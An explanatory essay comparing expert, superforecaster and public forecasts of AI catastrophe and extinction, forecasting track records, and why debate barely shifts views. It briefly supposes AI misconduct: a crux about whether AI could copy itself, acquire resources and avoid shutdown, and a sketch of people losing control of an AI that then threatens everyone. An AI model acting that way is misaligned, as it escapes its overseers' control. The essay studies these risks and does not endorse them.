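Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had far longer to think. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The table shows the median forecasts for AI published by the institute and Hadshar. A catastrophe here means AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

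| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups thought extinction was much less likely than a catastrophe. One argument in the teams was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little reason to devote resources to killing them.

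Experts also saw more risk than superforecasters from threats in general. The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. People who were more worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe, almost twice the chance they gave an AI catastrophe.

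Four months of discussion hardly changed the participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

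That last mistake lowered their scores. The organizers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so they scored the long-range questions partly on how well each person predicted the other participants' answers, a method known as reciprocal scoring. Those who predicted best gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts, the median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. But that group was only five people, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters may have scored well because they know one another and have often discussed forecasts together.

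The tournament's experts weren't typical of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end, and only about 30 people contributed to the AI experts' medians.

After the tournament, most participants answered a follow-up survey that asked them to assume AGI would arrive by 2070. The survey defined AGI as AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labor fully, or to transform the economy just as much. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ slightly from those in the table because not everyone took part.) Doubt that AGI would arrive by 2070 therefore explains part of the superforecasters' low estimates, but even when they assumed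 it would, their median was a sixth of the experts'.

### LEAP's forecasts for 2026 and beyond

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI catastrophe again in a LEAP survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026, using the same definition of catastrophe as the XPT. This time it asked for separate forecasts under its slow and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. The median expert gave these chances of a global catastrophe caused by AI:

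| By | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Both optimists and pessimists argued that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach 800 million deaths. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

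The 2% and 10% figures each apply to a single scenario. The experts' overall estimate for 2100 depends on how likely each scenario is and on the risk under moderate progress, which the institute did not report. If that risk is at least as high as under slow progress and no higher than under rapid progress, the overall estimate must lie between 2% and 10%, because it is a weighted average of the estimates for each scenario.

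The table below uses two sets of weights. The first treats the vote shares that experts predicted for each scenario in LEAP's first wave as probabilities, with 28% for slow progress, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid. The second uses 30% for slow, 55% for moderate and 15% for rapid. Its lower weight on rapid progress is closer to what economists and superforecasters gave when they divided 100% among similar scenarios.

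| Weights (slow, moderate, rapid) | Moderate risk is 2% | Moderate risk is 6% | Moderate risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28%, 49%, 23% | 3.8% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| 30%, 55%, 15% | 3.2% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

For example, the middle figure in the second row is 30% of 2%, plus 55% of 6%, plus 15% of 10%, or 5.4%. The choice of weights hardly affects the total. The assumption about moderate progress affects it much more, because that is the most likely scenario in both rows. The calculation also treats group medians as if they were one person's beliefs, and it combines a risk forecast from 2026 with weights based mostly on opinions from 2025. If experts now think rapid progress is more likely, the total should be higher. About 5% is a reasonable estimate, but anything from 3% to 8% would fit the answers.

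This is lower than the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT, and even LEAP's 10% for rapid progress is lower. Differences between the two panels could easily account for the drop, so it doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022. LEAP's panel is about eleven times as large as the group behind the XPT figure, includes economists and policy researchers, and has fewer people with ties to effective altruism.

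Some of the fivefold difference in catastrophic risk between slow and rapid progress may also reflect different assumptions about how capable AI already is, rather than the effect of speed. The same wave asked about losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But the forecasts already differed for 2026, at $25 billion and $31 billion, although almost half of that year was over. Progress in 2029 can't affect losses in 2026, so when forecasters imagine rapid progress by 2030, they apparently also imagine that AI is already more capable than they had thought.

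#### AI's share of all catastrophic risk

The median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated the share of each expert's total risk estimate that was due to AI. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

These figures imply that experts expect roughly the same danger from causes other than AI whether AI progress is rapid or slow. With rapid progress, the total risk is 15% and the AI risk is 10%, leaving about 5%. With slow progress, the AI risk is 2%, which is 30% of the total. The total is therefore just under 7%, again leaving about 5%. This suggests that experts don't expect rapid AI progress to do much, on balance, to prevent pandemics or nuclear war. Some forecasters questioned whether the two kinds of risk can be separated, because AI will be involved in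 almost any future disaster. If a government used AI to plan a nuclear strike, for example, it would be hard to say which category the deaths belonged in.

#### Smaller disasters

The experts are much more confident that AI will cause some serious harm. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, twice the public's figure. Superforecasters are rarely more worried than experts. Their higher figure here may come from a habit of considering how a low threshold and a long period, in this case 24 years, make an event more likely.

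Both groups thought that if such an event occurs, there is a 25% chance it will happen by 2031 and a 50% chance it will happen by 2035. For experts, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Most forecasters had mundane causes in mind, most often cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They mentioned transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon less often.

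LEAP also covered the spread of authoritarian rule, a harm that doesn't kill people directly. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. Experts and superforecasters expected about the same number in 2040. But assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight, which include the United States, India and Germany, will have become authoritarian by then. The 10% figure for catastrophe doesn't include this harm, though authoritarian rule could count as an existential catastrophe if it permanently took away humanity's control over its future.

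MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, used a looser definition of catastrophe and reported much higher estimates. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The experts rated 24 risks, from loss of privacy to dangerous capabilities. For 18 of them, the average expert saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody takes new precautions. Even with cost-effective precautions, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

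"Catastrophic" in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or an intangible harm such as the collapse of democratic norms. A million deaths is less than 1% of LEAP's threshold for a global catastrophe, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. LEAP's smaller disaster is a better comparison because it has the same financial threshold. Experts gave it about a 16% chance by 2031. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap heavily, so the true total would be lower, but probably still well above LEAP's figure. The researchers chose a five-year period so that experts could make grounded judgments instead of speculating, according to MIT Sloan. The numbers may still be too high, because someone considering 24 dangers one by one may give each a few percent without noticing what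 they add up to.

### People who work on AI safety

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The median year by which attendees gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. AGI here meant AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including manual ones.

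The question did not mention AI, although people often cite such numbers as estimates of AI risk. One attendee thought full extinction was fairly hard to cause and mostly had in mind effects such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. Attendees also understood disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% and added a significant chance of disempowerment, which need not make the future bad. Another wouldn't have counted a future as disempowerment if AI were in charge but reflected human preferences.

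Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

One commenter objected that the organizers had presented the results as the view of the field's leaders and key thinkers, after inviting people partly because they shared a set of ideas and having them read memos by prominent members of the same circle. The commenter thought the guests represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Others noted that critics of the dominant view and researchers who focus on present-day harms were unlikely to attend.

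An organizer accepted that the guest list was selective and thought this was fair for an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much influence. The organizer said that attendees' votes had soon determined which memos were most prominent, that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them, and that the results showed a wide range of views. This is a reasonable defense of the survey's findings on how to spend money, which the memos discussed, but not of the 25% figure, which depends mainly on who attended.

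Earlier surveys of safety researchers show how much that can matter. In one, 44 people estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its pessimism, averaged 80%, while respondents from other named organizations averaged 28%. A similar survey of 75 people, only one of whom named that institute as an employer, found an average of 23%, even though it also counted deliberate misuse of AI.

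Safety specialists know the arguments best, but they probably would not have chosen the work if they thought the danger was negligible. Their answers are good evidence of what people conclude once they take the problem seriously, but not of how many well-informed people would be persuaded to do so.

### Musk's figure compared with the surveys

In March 2024, Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 to 20%, without specifying a timeframe. No survey included exactly this question, but several included similar ones.

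| Group | Outcome and deadline | Answer | Main difference from Musk's question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Broader outcome |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | Has a deadline |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Has a deadline |
| XPT AI experts | Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | Assumes AGI |
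| XPT superforecasters | Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | Assumes AGI |
| LEAP experts | More than 10% of people die, by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% | Much milder outcome |
| Safety summit attendees | Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% | Broader outcome, any cause |

The XPT's question about 2200 is probably the best match for Musk's estimate. It assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, and Musk expects it long before then. Its deadline is also nearly two centuries away, so it barely limits the forecasts. Musk's range is about one and a half to three times the AI experts' 7% and three to seven times the superforecasters' 3%. The gaps are larger when his range is compared with the forecasts for 2100.

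LEAP's 10% is the chance of any AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, while Musk's figure is the chance of extinction. Most disasters of the kind LEAP describes would leave billions alive. AI experts in the XPT thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of that size. If the same ratio holds for LEAP's panel, its 10% implies about a 2.5% chance of extinction, and Musk's figure would be four to eight times higher. Hinton, with whom Musk said he agreed, gave his estimate for the next thirty years. Over roughly the same period, LEAP's experts gave a 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, even assuming rapid progress.

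Musk's estimate is two to four times the ESPAI median, but the mean lies inside his range. He is more worried than the typical AI researcher, though a sizable minority are at least as worried as he is. He appears less worried than the safety summit's attendees, but their question also covered disempowerment. Since he doubts that humans will stay in control, his answer to that question could be higher than theirs.

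### Are these probabilities evidence for decisions?

Governments usually have to act without certainty, and a 5% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of effort. But estimates of the risk from AI may be too unreliable to justify any. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI.

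The first way to estimate a probability is to count past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers' records, but there are no past cases of superintelligent AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can estimate how often a huge asteroid will hit the earth because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics connecting them to large ones. Nobody has an equivalent theory for whether people will lose control of a machine that doesn't exist yet. The last way is to trust the judgment of someone who has been right before.

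Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to explain why a good forecasting record doesn't show whether someone can judge the probability of very unlikely events. Two forecasters know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives an answer below 1%. The other does better only on events with a true probability under 1%, and then by a tiny amount. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another. Even an excellent record on elections and wars therefore can't show whether a forecaster's 1% estimate for extinction should be one in a million.

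This is a strong argument, and it applies to superforecasters as much as to AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, the superforecasters' do, because past research found that people trained in forecasting predict better than specialists. But that research covered the kinds of events that they themselves argue are too different from an AI catastrophe.

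More worrying still, people's answers change with how the question is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, it gave people examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. With eight billion people alive, a policy that cut the risk by a tenth would save 16 million lives on average according to the first answer, and about 27 according to the second.

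titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first. Percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 99, while odds suggest lotteries and lightning strikes. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be smaller for experts, who had mostly thought about the subject before, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the effect was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If experts' answers shrank by a factor of only a hundred, ESPAI's 5% would become 0.05%.

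Narayanan and Kapoor think the errors mostly make the risk look too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. titotal adds that people often give 5% to sound humble about a subject they know little about. An estimate of 5% for an eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next fifty years would be about 700 times too high.

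Errors that make the risk look too low are just as easy to find. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of getting past each of six stages. But a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages is more likely to survive the later ones, and Trump won. Arguments for low AI risk can go wrong in the same way when they multiply the probabilities of many doubtful steps. titotal, who lists errors of both kinds, concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

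Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends the use of probabilities against criticism from Narayanan and Kapoor. She works for Metaculus, so she has an interest in forecasting, but her main argument doesn't depend on it. She argues that people who attach numbers to their predictions about AI progress build up a record that others can check, which is impossible with a claim that AI "could be catastrophic" because it can never be wrong. In her view, probabilities should complement other tools, such as planning for several scenarios. Checking works well for milestones in the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think are worth forecasting, but not for extinction, since no one would survive to check the prediction.

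A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a better objection, that uncertainty about the risk counts against their own claims too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know this. They want policies that would be beneficial even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to be beneficial if the risk is high.

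Their answer is partly about political legitimacy. They believe a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so only those who want restrictions must justify their numbers. Many people would accept that for a ban on publishing AI models, but it is less convincing when the people exposed to the danger never agreed to it. MIT's report starts from the opposite principle and notes that most established risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and require action. But that standard was designed for risks engineers can measure, and the 10% here is an average of opinions.

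Comparisons within one survey are more useful than its absolute risk estimates. If everyone on LEAP's panel overestimated AI risk tenfold, they would still rate rapid progress about five times as dangerous as slow progress, because the error would affect both figures equally. A government could use that ratio to decide whether slowing down is worth considering, but not how much to give up for it.

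People may be able to make some decisions without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. XPT participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks. The experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' estimate, but both groups gave AI the largest share of the money.

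## How accurate have forecasts been, and why do informed people still disagree?

Most surveyed groups have underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability. Musk has made the opposite mistake, predicting that AI would reach much broader milestones sooner than it did. Nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction, and so far forecasters' accuracy about the near future has not correlated with how dangerous they think AI is.

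### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions it had asked in the XPT in 2022. It published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and discussed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests for language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). A fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI did so in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

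| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Multiplying the four probabilities in each column gives a result about 65 times as high for the experts as for the superforecasters. If the questions were independent, this would be strong grounds for preferring the experts' judgment on AI, but all four depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four.

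The participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster technological progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate.

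Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual participants failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend. A survey median therefore deserves more trust than a typical respondent's answer, but a good trend line, if there is one, is probably worth checking too.

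### Forecasts for 2025

A more enthusiastic group did better at forecasting benchmark scores. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of 421 people who took an AI Digest online survey around the start of 2025. The respondents predicted the best scores AI would reach by the end of that year on five tests related to AI research.

| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
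| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench predictions thought companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

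The same people did worse on events outside the laboratory. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But even tripling the true figure, which was the most growth many of them had in mind, gives only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew nearly fivefold. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

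The forecasters' record on danger was mixed. They thought OpenAI would probably raise its ratings of its models' cybersecurity and autonomy risks from low to medium, and it did. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, but it did that too. Many had doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise. These were partly forecasts of OpenAI's decisions, since the company rates its own models.

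### A Millennium Prize Problem, fourteen years early

In 2025, LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven math problems.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann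 Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). That fits LEAP's wording about substantial assistance, but it wouldn't meet the criteria of Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. As of June 2026, the median forecast on that question was December 2035, based on only 17 people.

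These proofs don't refute the experts' 60% forecast, because events given a 60% probability should happen about six times in ten. The proofs are only mild evidence in favor of someone more confident, because a person who had said 90% gave the outcome one and a half times as much probability.

The timing is more surprising. If the chance were the same every year, the experts' 60% over fifteen years would imply about a 6% chance of success in the first year. Most of them presumably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, which would make their first-year figure even lower. Even so, it isn't unusual for an event with a 6% chance to happen when a panel answers dozens of questions.

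Several such cases would be harder to excuse. Suppose a panel forecasts ten events, each with a 6% chance of happening in the first year. If the events are independent and the forecasts are well judged, there is only about a 2% chance that three or more will happen that year. AI milestones tend to arrive together, because one better model can reach several at once, so three early arrivals would be weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the 2% figure implies. They would still suggest that the panel misjudged the general speed of progress.

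Counting only the long-range forecasts that have resolved makes forecasters look too cautious, even if they were equally likely to err in either direction. If an event forecast for 2040 has already happened, the forecast was too late, but nobody can show that such a forecast was too early until 2040. The XPT's benchmark questions are fairer evidence because they had fixed dates that had passed, and participants underestimated progress on those too.

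Forecasters who had just seen AI make progress in mathematics also disagreed about how soon another Millennium problem would be solved. In a later LEAP survey, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that one would be solved by the end of 2026, Williams reports. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. But 182 forecasters gave a 58% chance in Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, which counted solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

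### How long a task can AI complete?

LEAP's panelists also forecast the 80% time horizon of AI models, which is the length of software task that a model has an 80% chance of completing. The nonprofit METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates each model's horizon by fitting a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of success. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

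On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast and was close to the other two, with almost eight months left. More capable models have come out since, so the final figure will probably be higher than all three medians.

The panelists expected progress to slow down. Their forecast of a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies doubling about every seven months. The recent doubling time was nearer four months, which would have given about 6.4 hours. The median expert also expected an eight-hour horizon only by 2030, although even with a seven-month doubling time, going from 3 hours and 6 minutes to eight hours would take less than a year.

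Cotra, who works at METR, had a similar experience forecasting the horizon for 50% success. In January 2026 she predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and she already thought her forecasts were much too conservative.

Scoring anyone on the exact figures is risky, though. The confidence interval for that 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), a forum writer called ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis,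 but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short, which is far more than the gap between 3.1 and 3.4 hours.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always increase difficulty by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Someone who extrapolated from progress in the 2-to-30-minute range might have predicted the date of a later milestone correctly, but for the wrong reason.

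### Too late and too early

Musk has erred in the other direction, predicting advances sooner than they came. AI Forecast Ledger lists as a miss his prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Others have also expected progress too soon. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) revisited arguments for very fast progress that he had found reasonably compelling. They suggested that AI would have a 50% time horizon of about eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, with the horizon doubling every 135 days instead of the historical 210, but there had been no very large jump.

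AI has beaten most experts' forecasts on tests with clear answers but fallen short of Musk's forecasts of general intelligence. It has improved fastest where a computer can check its work, because developers can then train a model by rewarding it for success millions of times. They can't easily do that for work such as choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to appear.

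METR's latest tests fit this explanation. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported them in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker at those that require judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

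AI models can score well on tests and still fall short at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities. A forecaster could therefore have predicted every test score correctly and still gone wrong by treating the scores as a measure of general intelligence.

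AI could quickly get better at tasks whose results are hard to check. Williams points out that proving the Riemann hypothesis resembles the mathematical work needed to make AI models more capable, so skill at checkable tasks might speed up progress on the others. He also considers the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

### Does accuracy about AI carry over to extinction?

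The XPT's organizers hoped to use accuracy on short-range questions to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This was a weak test. Many of its 38 questions were about climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, so a participant could score well overall and still be badly wrong about AI. Luck also strongly affects any score based on so few outcomes. A real link between accuracy and views on extinction might therefore not have shown up in the results.

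A better test wouldn't settle the matter either, because benchmark forecasts cover only AI's capabilities, which are the first step toward a catastrophe. After that, someone has to give the AI access to important systems or lose control of it, the AI has to act in a way that threatens everyone, and people's defenses have to fail. A forecaster who predicted the Olympiad medal might be good at judging how fast AI learns mathematics but have no insight into these later steps.

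The superforecasters' misses count against their low extinction estimates to the extent that those estimates depended on AI progressing slowly. But in the tournament's follow-up survey, when the superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate roughly quadrupled and was still a sixth of the AI experts'. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if the two groups agreed on timing.

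More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts' forecast will have been closer on timing, but there will still be no evidence to settle the disagreement over extinction.

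### Why debate did not produce agreement

The XPT's participants answered identical questions for the same prizes, so differences in wording and the commercial interests of AI executives cannot explain their disagreement. They also had four months to persuade one another but barely changed their forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a more focused study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), with 22 people who disagreed sharply. The concerned participants, all specialists in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

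Again, neither side moved much toward the other. One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected learning the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them, or one percentage point out of twenty.

Some of this stubbornness follows from how probabilities are updated. Suppose both sides agree that a new piece of evidence is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. By the standard rule, each side should triple its odds. The skeptic goes from 0.12% to about 0.36%, and the concerned person from 20% to about 43%. Both have interpreted the evidence the same way and updated correctly, but the gap between them has more than doubled in percentage points. Bringing the skeptic up to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as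 likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and debates seldom produce evidence that strong.

The two sides agreed more when they considered a longer period and a wider range of harms. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. The skeptics seem to have expected serious harm to come later or to stop short of extinction, which must explain much of the disagreement about this century.

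Events may change forecasters' minds more than arguments do. In summer 2025, LEAP's superforecasters most often thought that AI's impact by 2040 would be like that of a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards. By spring 2026, the most common choice was a "technology of the century", such as electricity. In those months they had watched AI improve, but had not been in a structured debate with worried specialists. Their views on extinction may be slower to change, since only a serious disaster would bear on them as directly.

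### Who answers, and what they have read

The AI Digest's survey shows how much a result can depend on who takes part. It used the same definition of HLMI as ESPAI had about a year earlier, but its respondents were recruited mainly through posts on X and a newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, whereas ESPAI's combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2047. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, such as extinction, while 38% of ESPAI's respondents gave 10% or more.

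A year of progress can explain some of the difference in dates, but it can hardly explain why twice the share were seriously worried. People who subscribe to a newsletter about the future of AI tend to expect dramatic change. Most of the 421 respondents were also early in their careers. Of the 73% who reported some professional or academic experience in AI, four-fifths had five years or less.

A selected group can still be right. These respondents predicted benchmarks well, and those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. But because of selection, the share of worried people in a sample is weak evidence of their share in the field. This also applies to surveys with more careful recruitment, because most of the people invited to ESPAI and LEAP never answered. Nobody knows whether the researchers who didn't answer are less worried, too busy or tired of the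 subject.

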